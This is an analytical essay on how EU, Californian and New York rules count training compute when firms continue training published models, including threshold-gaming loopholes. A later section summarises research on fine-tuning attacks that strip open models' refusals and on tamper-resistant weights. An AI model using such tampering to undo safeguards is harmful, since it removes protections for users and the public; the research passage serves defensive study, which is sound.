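Lawmakers who set trigger thresholds have also had to decide whose training counts towards them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed answer. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on these models, and it bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

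The EU AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, the firm that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or paid. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and gives its provider heavier duties.

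### Further training by the publisher

Under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider, or by others on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. A's compute total therefore keeps growing if A continues training the model after releasing the weights. If A releases a model at 9×10^24 FLOP and then uses 2×10^24 for reinforcement learning, its total is 1.1×10^25. A must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the 10^25 threshold, which may be well before the training ends.

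The Commission evidently counts training after release toward a model's total compute, since it tells providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle. However, a recital of the Act, an explanatory passage, describes the total as compute that enhances a model "prior to deployment", which might exclude that training.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission's preliminary guidelines would have treated a provider's modification of its own model as a distinct model once it used about 3×10^21 FLOP, a third of the threshold then proposed for general-purpose models. The final version dropped this rule. The compute test for new models now applies only to modifications by other firms, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

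In an FAQ, the European Commission explains that developers constantly make small changes after release and often sell a heavily post-trained version under a new name. It couldn't find a good boundary between changes that matter and changes that don't, so for now it treats every version that one provider builds from the same pre-training run as the same model.

A provider that keeps building on an old pre-training run carries over its compute total, but it may also keep the old compliance deadline. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that this grace period may cover a version released today. Outsiders may be unable to tell which releases qualify, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

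### When another firm becomes the provider

Firm B, which downloads A's model and has no arrangement with A, falls under another part of the guidelines. The Commission borrows from EU product law the idea that a large enough change to a product can make it a new one. B becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is whether B's training used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

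The Commission set the threshold as a share of the original model's compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a billion extra tokens takes ten times as many operations if the model has ten times as many parameters, so a fixed threshold would cover the large model's modifier but not the small one's. The Commission's only stated reason for choosing one third is that it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. A much smaller one can do so too, as with the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, which used only about a fifth of its base model's compute.

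In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models and that those making small changes should not face every obligation. The guidelines' one-third compute threshold is only an indicator, so the Commission could treat the developer of something like R1-Zero as a provider even below it, because the model had plainly changed. But a firm that relied on the published number would have reason to complain.

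B may not know how much compute A used. If B can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed line:

- a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, if the base model has systemic risk
- a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, if it doesn't

B has little reason to claim not to know A's training compute and use either substitute. If the base model used more than 10^25 FLOP, a third of its actual compute is at least 3.3×10^24, so the substitute is never higher. For a smaller base model, the substitute can be far stricter. If A used 6×10^24 FLOP, a third is 2×10^24, sixty times the substitute. B would do better to estimate A's compute from the parameter count in the published file and a defensible guess at the number of training tokens.

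B also has to be acting for itself. Who controls the weights may be an important factor. The Commission gives the example of a customer who fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service. The developer still holds those weights, so the training may count as the developer's. When a model is published, B holds the weights, and B's training adds to A's ledger only if B is working on A's behalf.

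In one unusual case, B becomes the provider of a model whose training compute came entirely from A. If A clearly excludes the model from the EU market, and B builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission regards B as the provider of the model itself.

### What goes into the total

For an ordinary general-purpose model, training compute means the operations that directly contribute to updating the weights. To judge whether a model has reached 10^25 FLOP, the Commission uses a broader count, which it calls cumulative. A provider must generally include in that count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

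| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | yes |
| Training the existing weights that a developer merges or starts from | yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | need not |
| Training a parent model used for distillation | need not |
| Training reward models and other helpers that score the model's attempts | need not |
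| Evaluations and safety tests that only diagnose | need not |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | need not |

The second row comes from paragraph 121 and is the closest current law comes to transfer. It covers developers who merge models and those who integrate existing weights, "for example through weight initialisation". A continuer does this when it starts from A's finished weights instead of random numbers.

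Paragraph 121 also covers a case that a per-developer cap would miss. If B and C improve A's model and A then adopts C's version, A's total has to include B's and C's training, because A's new model contains their weights. The Commission gives no formula for merging two models with a shared ancestor. Counting the ancestor's training once seems the natural reading, because the rule covers the compute used to train the combined weights and the ancestor was trained only once.

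Different rules apply when a model is trained on another model's output. When Thinking Machines generated post-training data with Kimi K2.5, it would not have needed to count the compute that trained Kimi. It would have needed to count the compute it used to run Kimi, if it kept the data private. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. A developer that puts the dataset online may not have to count any of the compute used to generate it, because the Commission reasons that public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. That exemption makes sense for someone scraping the web, but its wording doesn't exclude the firm that made the data.

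The EU's compute count follows a model's weights and includes, to a limited extent, the compute used to produce data. Aguirre's definition would instead pass on a teacher model's entire training compute to the student model.

### Adding A's compute to B's

Suppose A's model took 6×10^24 FLOP and B trains it with another 5×10^24. A third of A's total is 2×10^24. B has used two and a half times that, so B becomes the provider of the modified model. Under paragraph 121, the new model's total is

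6×10^24 + 5×10^24 = 1.1×10^25 FLOP,

which is above the presumption of systemic risk, although neither firm spent 10^25.

Whether the Commission would apply that sum to B depends on how two sections of the guidelines are read with the rest. Section 3.2.1 limits an ordinary modifier's duties to its own modification, so B must document what it changed, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and summarise that data. Section 3.2.2 covers only modifications of models already classified as having systemic risk. The modified model inherits that classification, and the modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties. A's model, at 6×10^24 FLOP, had no such classification, so Section 3.2.2 doesn't apply to B.

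B could argue that it should answer only for the 5×10^24 FLOP it added. The Commission justifies placing systemic-risk duties on modifiers by pointing to base models that already carry systemic risk, and the Act's recital on modification refers to limited duties.

The better reading seems to be that the compute used for the original model and for the modification is added together. The Act's presumption applies to any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total, with no exception for modified ones. In a footnote on notification, the Commission lists two separate reasons why a firm may have to notify it. The first is that the model's total passes the threshold, and the second is that the model results from a large modification of one that already had high-impact capabilities. Section 3.2.2 explains the second reason, which would still matter if the compute is added together.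 The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, and a continuation of that model might also stay below 10^25. Without Section 3.2.2, the modified model could lose the classification.

B would then have to do much more than document its changes. Section 3.2.2 applies the full systemic-risk obligations without limiting them to the modification, and B probably could not test the changes made with its 5×10^24 FLOP for danger separately from the rest of the model.

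B could still try to rebut the presumption. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission treats that level as changing over time. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. Grok 4 took about 45 times as much compute as B's model, so B would have a reasonable case. But B carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

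Measurement error alone could decide whether B's model is reported as reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider honestly believes are accurate to within 30%, so B might report 9×10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total is 1.1×10^25 and stay within the permitted margin.

The next table applies both tests, with the sum counted as paragraph 121 suggests, to five combinations.

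| Base model, FLOP | Continuation, FLOP | A third of the base | Is the continuer a provider? | Total, FLOP | Who takes on systemic-risk duties for the new model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10^24 | 5×10^24 | 2×10^24 | yes | 1.1×10^25 | the continuer |
| 6×10^24 | 3×10^24 | 2×10^24 | yes | 9×10^24 | nobody |
| 9×10^24 | 2×10^24 | 3×10^24 | no | 1.1×10^25 | apparently nobody |
| 1.5×10^25 | 6×10^24 | 5×10^24 | yes | 2.1×10^25 | the continuer |
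| 1.5×10^25 | 4×10^24 | 5×10^24 | no | 1.9×10^25 | unclear |

Two of the models have the same total, 1.1×10^25 FLOP, but only one requires notifying the Commission. A continuer that adds 2×10^24 to A's base of 9×10^24 stays under a third of the base, so it isn't a provider and has no total to report. A isn't responsible for a stranger's training, so its own total remains 9×10^24. If A had done the same training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The same difference can arise for any base between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding just under a third can take such a model past 10^25. The largest model that could avoid notification this way in one step is just under 1.33×10^25 FLOP.

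When B builds on the model of an unrelated developer A, A's ledger thus stays frozen until B's added compute exceeds one third of A's, and then A's compute transfers to B's ledger. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the same structure with a 15% line. If the threshold only triggers duties, the transfer means some testing and reporting for B. If the threshold were instead a cap of 10^25 FLOP, B could lawfully add 3×10^24 FLOP to A's 9×10^24, but one more operation would put B more than 20% over the limit.

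### Many small modifications

The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification", as if each firm made only one. They contain no rule for adding up the compute used for several modifications.

Suppose B further trains A's 6×10^24 FLOP model in five rounds of 10^24 FLOP each. Each round is half the one-third threshold of 2×10^24 FLOP, but the total is well over it. The natural approach is to add the rounds, because the test is whether the model B puts on the market differs significantly from A's, and all five rounds contribute to that difference. A firm that split its training to stay under the threshold would be relying on a single noun in a non-binding document.

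The case is harder when a different firm makes each modification. B adds 1.9×10^24 FLOP and publishes the result, C adds the same to B's version, and D does the same to C's. The total reaches 1.17×10^25, though each firm has used less than a third of A's original compute. The Commission doesn't specify whether the "original model" for D is A's or C's. If it is A's, and D is responsible for every difference between A's model and its own, D becomes a provider because of training that B and C did and may not have disclosed. If D is responsible only for its own training, the chain can grow to any length without any of the modifiers becoming a provider. A later firm that did pass the one-third threshold would have to count the whole chain's compute under paragraph 121.

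Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines identify who must keep a model's documentation accurate after a modification too small to create a new provider. Fine-tuning on new data can give the model different biases and risks, and if nobody updates the documents, the Act's transparency rules fail. Orrick infers that responsibility stays with the original provider, even if it had no part in the change.

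That might work for a developer that sells fine-tuning through its own service and can see what its customers do, but it is close to impossible for a publisher whose weights anyone can download. The Commission shifts the duties to the modifier after a large modification because, it reasons, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the modification will change the model's systemic risk. A publisher is no better able to foresee the combined effect of twenty small modifications.

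### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal wouldn't affect copies already held by developers building on the model.

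The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the regulator prefers technical discussions with companies and keeps its formal powers for when those fall short. It could therefore settle the question of repeated modifications informally, but a firm outside the discussions wouldn't learn the answer.

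A regulation amending the EU AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. It did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to pass the one-third threshold and called the test "primarily forward-looking". Cost is unlikely to keep the number low. A third of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute is about 3.2×10^24 FLOP, which would cost roughly $3 million at the prices Pistillo and Villalobos used. Reinforcement learning now gives firms a reason to spend that much on someone else's model.

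A firm that continues training an older model may also face an earlier deadline than the model's publisher. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so it has until August 2027 to comply. A firm that used more than about 1.3×10^25 FLOP to train that model further and released the result today would apparently be the provider of a new model and would have to comply immediately.

### "A preceding foundation model" in California

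California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". SB 53 sets no separate threshold for further training of an existing model, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 set one at 3×10^25 operations.

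A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

For a firm's own models, the clause works much like the EU's lifecycle rule. If a firm trains a model with 9×10^25 operations, publishes it and later trains it with another 2×10^25, the result is a frontier model. SB 53 sets no time limit on counting the earlier compute, and releasing the model makes no difference.

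The law is less clear if B adds 6×10^25 operations to A's model, for a total of 1.5×10^26. On a plain reading, B's model seems to be a frontier model, because A's model precedes it and B has modified A's model. The legislature wrote "a preceding foundation model", not "its preceding foundation model", and nothing in the definition of a foundation model depends on who trained it. But the phrase could mean only the developer's own earlier model. The clause mentions the original training run and "the developer" together, which suggests that the same firm trained and modified the model, and its obvious purpose is to stop a firm from leaving post-training out of its count.

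That still may not make B a frontier developer. SB 53 defines one as a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. B used 6×10^25 operations, and it would be odd to say that B also used A's 9×10^25. A regulator could reply that the definition refers back to the rule for counting operations, which includes the original training run, so A's operations count toward B's total.

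The reply would make SB 53 too broad. Suppose someone publishes a model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations and a hospital fine-tunes it on medical notes. If the hospital inherits that total, it becomes a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report, however little training it did itself. The EU avoids this result with its one-third test. SB 53 has no such test, and the only part of its definition that could prevent the same result is the requirement that the person used the computing power. Read that way, California's compute ledger resets when an unrelated developer builds on the weights. Only the operations that developer performs itself can make it a frontier developer, even though its model may have crossed the threshold.

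The question hasn't mattered much so far, because the largest published models are well below 10^26 operations. Anyone who continued training Llama 3.1 405B would have to add more than 6×10^25 operations to reach the threshold. The question would become a practical problem if someone published a model closer to that total. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

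SB 53's counting clause doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data. If B trains a new model on the outputs of A's model, it isn't obvious that B has modified a preceding model, so A's operations probably stay out of the count.

### New York and Congress

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, so a distilled model could qualify with far fewer than 10^26 operations of its own. The EU, by contrast, lets the developer of a distilled model leave the parent's training out of the compute count.

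Under the 2025 version, if a developer transferred its full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient took on the developer's legal responsibilities. The publisher of an openly licensed model keeps its copyright and gives everyone permission to use the model, so publishing the weights would not have moved the publisher's duties to B.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to rebuild it around California's framework. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and its $500 million revenue line for large developers. Firms that build on other developers' models are likely to face the same uncertainty about preceding models in both states, though each state's regulators and courts may resolve it differently.

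Congress has not enacted a compute threshold of its own. The FRONTIER Act, which would set one, is only a bill.

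## Whether a developer can release just under a cap and leave the rest to others

A developer that has nearly reached a cap can publish its model and let other firms add the compute it may not. In the example with a cap of 10^25 FLOP, A stops at 9×10^24 and can later download C's version, which took 2.1×10^25 to train. Under a reset or a per-developer cap, nobody has broken a rule.

### What the publisher gains and loses

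A gets the improved model only if B and C publish their versions. B has paid for 6×10^24 FLOP of training and may prefer to keep its version private and sell access to it. A could reduce that risk with a licence that requires anyone who sells a modified version to publish its weights, as some open-source software licences do for code. A regulator might see such a clause as a clue that A planned for others to continue the training, though some developers would want one for reasons unrelated to the cap.

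Developer A also gains users, some of whom may later pay it for hosting or support. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b drew over 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A free model also hurts any rival that charges for a closed one of similar quality. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes partly from the open-weight developer Z.AI, list "countering the concentration of AI capability in a small number of well-resourced firms" among the benefits of open release.

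In exchange, A gives up exclusive use and any say over who continues the model. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can adapt a published model cheaply and earn money that would otherwise go to its trainer. If someone trains it to produce harmful material, the original developer's reputation may suffer. A's rivals can download C's version on the same day as A, so the strategy gives A a better model without putting it ahead of them. A firm whose business depends on having the best model therefore has little reason to try it. The strategy suits a firm that earns its money from chips or cloud services, or one that is behind and wants to make the leader's product less valuable.

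The strategy probably works best with an unfinished model. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that developers could publish a pre-trained base model to keep its compute out of the count. A would use nearly the whole cap on pre-training and leave B the reinforcement learning, where a FLOP may add more capability. The release would look normal, since developers often publish a base model alongside the finished one.

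### Partners, affiliates and strangers

Some rules treat B differently depending on its connection to A. B may be an affiliate of A, an independent partner that has agreed to do the second half of the work, or a stranger who found the weights online. The table gives the compute that B could lawfully add to A's model in each case. The last row uses the EU's 10^25 threshold as if it were a cap.

| Rule | Affiliate | Partner by agreement | Stranger |
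|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Reset, no safeguards | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Reset, with a six-month look-back | 10^24 at first, then 10^25 | 10^24 at first, then 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Freeze, allowance of 10^23 | 10^23 | 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Per-developer cap | 10^24, shared with A | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| EU guidelines | 10^24 if it acts for A | 10^24 if it acts for A | 3×10^24 |

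Under transfer and the freeze, who B is makes no difference. Under the other rules, a stranger can use more compute than A has left. Under a per-developer cap, so can a partner, unless the regulator counts A's and the partner's compute together.

Under EU rules, work done on the publisher's behalf counts towards the publisher's model. If several firms develop a model together, the provider is typically their coordinator but can be the consortium itself, according to the law firm Freshfields. Two firms can't split the work under a signed agreement and claim that there are two models, though an unwritten agreement is much harder to prove.

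A could also work with developers it hasn't chosen, for example by offering $5 million for the best public model built on its weights. It would have no agreement with most of the entrants and would pay only the winner, yet several firms may spend heavily because A asked them to. Casper, Bailey and Schreier acknowledge that detailed standards will have to deal with crowdsourced development, but don't propose a rule. A regulator could reasonably treat A as a coordinator because it organised the contest, and add the winner's compute to A's ledger. Adding every losing entrant's compute would be harder to justify.

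If strangers continue training A's model without being asked, A's intentions hardly matter and are almost impossible to establish. Even an honest developer will train to just below the cap if it wants the best model it can lawfully have, so the regulator can't treat a release at 9.9×10^24 FLOP as a sign of a scheme.

### Whether developers aim below thresholds

No cap is in force, so the only evidence could come from thresholds that trigger duties. Several authors expect developers to avoid crossing these thresholds. The AI developer Cohere warned in *The Limits of Thresholds* that such rules could lead developers to "game compute thresholds rather than meaningfully address risks". Erben and colleagues think that each definition of cumulative compute creates an incentive for "architectures that comply technically while circumventing the spirit of compute accounting". These are predictions,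 and Pistillo and Villalobos describe the loopholes they identify as potential.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether models cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and no developer is known to have said that it kept a model under either line to avoid the duties. Threshold gaming in AI is therefore unproven, and there is hardly any data for a good test. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and none known above 10^26. Many of the totals are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI's benchmark method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a closed model at 9×10^24 could appear anywhere from about 4×10^24 to 2×10^25, which would blur any cluster.

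A second approach would compare the number of models above a compute threshold with a forecast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Even if forty developers held back, the count could easily stay within that range.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training used an estimated 9.7×10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU's 10^25 line, but the model was probably not sized to stay under it. The EU also counts post-training, and the remaining 3×10^23 FLOP is half of what R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used on a smaller base. A developer trying to stay under the line would have left itself more room. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, but better training methods explain that at least as well as an effort to stay under a cap. Under California's law, a single model above 10^26 FLOP makes a firm a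 frontier developer, so keeping its other models below that level avoids only some of the reporting.

Growth also makes it harder to stay under a threshold. A developer whose training runs grow fivefold a year would go from 9×10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in about three and a half weeks. To avoid the EU's duties for a year, it would have to train with a fifth of the compute it would otherwise have used, while its competitors' runs kept growing.

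Economists have better evidence from French labour law, where many duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees, such as setting up a works council and having a formal plan for larger redundancies. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found more than twice as many with 49 employees as with 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would, and cost the country 3.4% of GDP once they allowed for wages that don't easily fall. Some of the drop at 50 came from how firms reported their size, since it was much smaller in payroll declarations than in tax filings. A developer that estimates its own FLOP within the EU's 30% margin has similar room to choose a convenient figure.

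A developer that releases a model just under a cap could gain from another firm's further training, whereas most of the French firms that stopped growing, or said they had, gained nothing from what other firms did. Erben and colleagues argue that compute thresholds resist circumvention because a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model. That holds for a firm working alone. But when developer B continues training developer A's model, the model benefits from both firms' compute, while each firm's ledger records only part of it.

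Few firms seem to have done large-scale further training on another developer's released model by mid-2025. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European Commission's AI Office assumed at the time that no existing modification was big enough to bring the modifier under the EU's systemic-risk rules.

### Counting the publisher's own return and its helpers

The look-back period counts a developer's own recent releases against its cap. This barely restricts open research, because it applies only to the publisher and everyone else can use the weights from the first day. It also does little to stop a developer from releasing a model just under the cap and waiting for others to train it further. To cover that case, the rule would have to count all the compute used to produce the weights the developer downloads, as paragraph 121 of the EU guidelines does. Even then, the developer could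 use another developer's improved version without training it.

A rule on helpers needs a test for when another developer is working for the publisher. The clearest signs are payment, free chips, early access to the weights and unpublished training data. But publishers also give these things to universities. If any support made a laboratory's work count as the publisher's, cautious firms would stop helping, and the laboratories with the least money would lose most. Open release "allows less well-resourced researchers to build upon existing systems", as Tse and colleagues write. Exempting small projects would protect most of these laboratories. If support for projects below 10^22 FLOP never counted, a publisher could fund hundreds of academic projects, provided that no lineage combined too many of them.

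### A lower cap for models meant for publication

A regulator could instead assume that someone will continue every published model and leave room for it in advance. If K is the cap and continuers can be expected to add a share s of the base model's compute, a developer that plans to publish has to stop at

K / (1 + s).

If n continuers in a row each add that share, the limit falls to K / (1 + s)^n. The table uses a cap of 10^25 and shares from earlier examples. Its last column converts the reserve for one continuation into time, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months.

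| Expected addition | Largest base, one continuation | Largest base, three in a row | Progress given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (Pistillo and Villalobos's test) | 8.7×10^24 | 6.6×10^24 | 1.8 months |
| 20% (R1-Zero) | 8.3×10^24 | 5.8×10^24 | 2.4 months |
| One third (the EU's test) | 7.5×10^24 | 4.2×10^24 | 3.7 months |
| 100% | 5×10^24 | 1.3×10^24 | 9 months |

None of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared lists a separate threshold for models meant for publication. The closest argument for one comes from Tse and colleagues, who want an open-weight model to reach a danger threshold at a lower capability than a closed one, because anyone can modify the weights and the publisher can't monitor or withdraw them. But their framework covers only misuse and accidents. They deliberately leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release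 makes it worse. Since several cap proposals are mainly about loss of control, a lower threshold for open models would need a further argument there.

Whether a reserve helps also depends on the rule for continuers. Under reset it's useless, because B may add 10^25 FLOP to a base of any size. Transfer already keeps the final model under the cap, so a reserve would only stop A from using all the headroom and leaving none for others. A reserve fits best with a freeze. If everyone who continues A's model shares one allowance of 10^23 FLOP, A can stop at 9.9×10^24 and the total can't exceed 10^25. A gives up only 1% of the compute it could have used, much less than with the reserves in the table, which are based on guesses about what strangers will do.

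Developers of open models would object that the reserve applies only to them. A closed developer could use the full 10^25 FLOP and sell access to a better model, while an open developer would fall two to four months behind even if no one else ever modified its weights. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are already 6 to 12 months behind. Under the reserve, a firm that had trained a model to 9.9×10^24 FLOP for its own use also couldn't later publish it.

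Tse and colleagues mention controlled downloads for approved users as one alternative. These keep many of the benefits of openness, and a regulator would know who might continue training the model and could ask about their compute. The publisher would then not need the reserve, at least until somebody leaked the weights.

### Weights that resist further training

Some researchers are trying to build models that are hard to modify after release. Most of this work concerns harmful changes, such as removing a model's refusals or teaching it about biological weapons. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps (weight updates) of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences withstand only several hundred when other people test them. They write that "with enough fine-tuning on enough data, safeguards for any model can be undone".

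Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested whether 21 open models, five of them with extra defences, would still refuse harmful requests after nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched for the most effective settings and accepted only results that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%. Every model failed against at least one attack, and each model's worst result was above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

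Filtering looks more durable. A developer removes text on a dangerous subject before pre-training, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried this with text related to biological threats. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material as models with post-training defences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring the knowledge took up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the result and argues that filtering may add little or no resistance.

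Even at face value, these amounts of training are tiny compared with a cap. If a model with 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, needed the same 305 million tokens, the formula gives about 9×10^19 FLOP. That is about a hundredth of the level at which MIRI's treaty would start monitoring, and about a ten-thousandth of the 10^24 FLOP that B has left under transfer.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, improved on filtering alone by training the model to do badly on the unwanted subject at intervals throughout pre-training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The larger figure is still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pre-training. Resistance to this retraining grew with model size in their tests, which stopped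 at a billion parameters.

These methods wouldn't stop B from making A's model better at mathematics or programming, and their designers don't want them to. Glarou and Jaggi count it a success that general ability barely suffers. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) presents a defence that deliberately keeps ordinary fine-tuning possible, and it considers only attackers with small budgets. These methods therefore don't stop a developer from releasing just under a cap on general capability and leaving the rest to others.

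Two projects from early 2026 try to slow all further training. Wang and colleagues chose 70% of a model's weights soon after training began, updated only those, and published all the weights without disclosing which ones they had trained. An outsider who trains the model also changes the untrained weights, which disturbs what the model has learned. On a test of whether a sentence answers a question, ordinary fine-tuning raised an unprotected model from 51% to 79%, but a protected one only to 64%. On a test of sentiment, the unprotected model scored 83% and the protected one 76%. The method reduced the gains but did not remove them, and they tested it only on two small models. B, with 10^24 FLOP available, would have far more ways to get round it.

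Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, rescaled parts of a finished model so that its answers stayed the same but normal training updates became unstable. The change took less than 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion parameters and defeated the standard training methods they tried. They also proved that a continuer who understands the defence can undo it by making the model larger, and that the extra compute grows only in proportion to the added size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down. Their analysis excludes anyone who can afford to train from scratch or distil the model, and a firm that spends millions of dollars on continuation can at least distil it.

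A defence that worked against all training would harm open research the most. Tse and colleagues value open weights partly because people can adapt them to neglected languages and to "specialized professional tasks that proprietary developers might not prioritize". They add that some research on safety and on how models work internally needs direct access to the weights. Wang and colleagues would let the publisher give trusted users the list of trained weights, which partly restores fine-tuning. A could then give the list to its partner B and refuse it to everyone else. This would preserve the arrangement a regulator most wants to prevent, and a hospital would need A's permission to train the model on its own records.

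## How much further training adds to a published model

None of the published defences would stop a firm with a few million dollars from training A's model further. The importance of a ledger rule therefore depends on how much B's compute adds to the model.

Matthew Barnett, a different researcher from the Barnett who catalogued pre-training innovations, proposed a measure for this in a 2023 analysis for Epoch AI. He called it adjusted compute. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain it, this is the compute a developer would need to train a model from scratch to the level that a recycled model reached. If A's base took T FLOP and B adds c, it can take the form

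adjusted compute = T + r × c

where r is the worth of one FLOP of B's training, in FLOP of training from scratch. Transfer charges B as if r were 1. If r is much higher, a short continuation does the work of a far larger run, and if r is near zero, B's ledger fills up with operations that achieved little. The value of r depends on how B continues the model and on what A had already done to it.

### More pre-training

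B can carry on predicting the next token, using text that A didn't have. The 2022 Chinchilla paper, the source of the scaling law behind the 15% test, also splits a model's loss into parts:

loss = E + a/N^0.34 + b/D^0.28

Here E is the error that no model can remove, a and b are constants fitted to experiments, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Training on more text shrinks only the last term. Doubling D cuts that term by 18% and a tenfold increase cuts it by 48%, but the term for network size stays the same because B keeps A's network. A developer who starts from scratch with the same total compute can choose a larger network, so each FLOP that B adds is worth less the longer B trains.

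Good new text is also scarce, because the publisher will have used most of what is public. Firms that continue pre-training therefore tend to pick one field. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) compares the gains from adapting Alibaba's open Qwen models to medicine. A model with 0.5 billion parameters reached its full relative gain after 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, and one with 7 billion needed about 10^20 for a comparable improvement. Larger models needed more compute for each percentage point, but smaller ones had a lower ceiling. One of the smallest did slightly worse on multiple-choice questions after the training than before it.

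These amounts are tiny compared with a cap. If the compute needed rose in proportion to model size, a hospital adapting a model with 49 billion active parameters would need around 7×10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which MIRI's treaty starts monitoring. The results also support the European Commission's reason for setting its threshold as a share of the base model's compute, since the same kind of change took more compute on a larger model.

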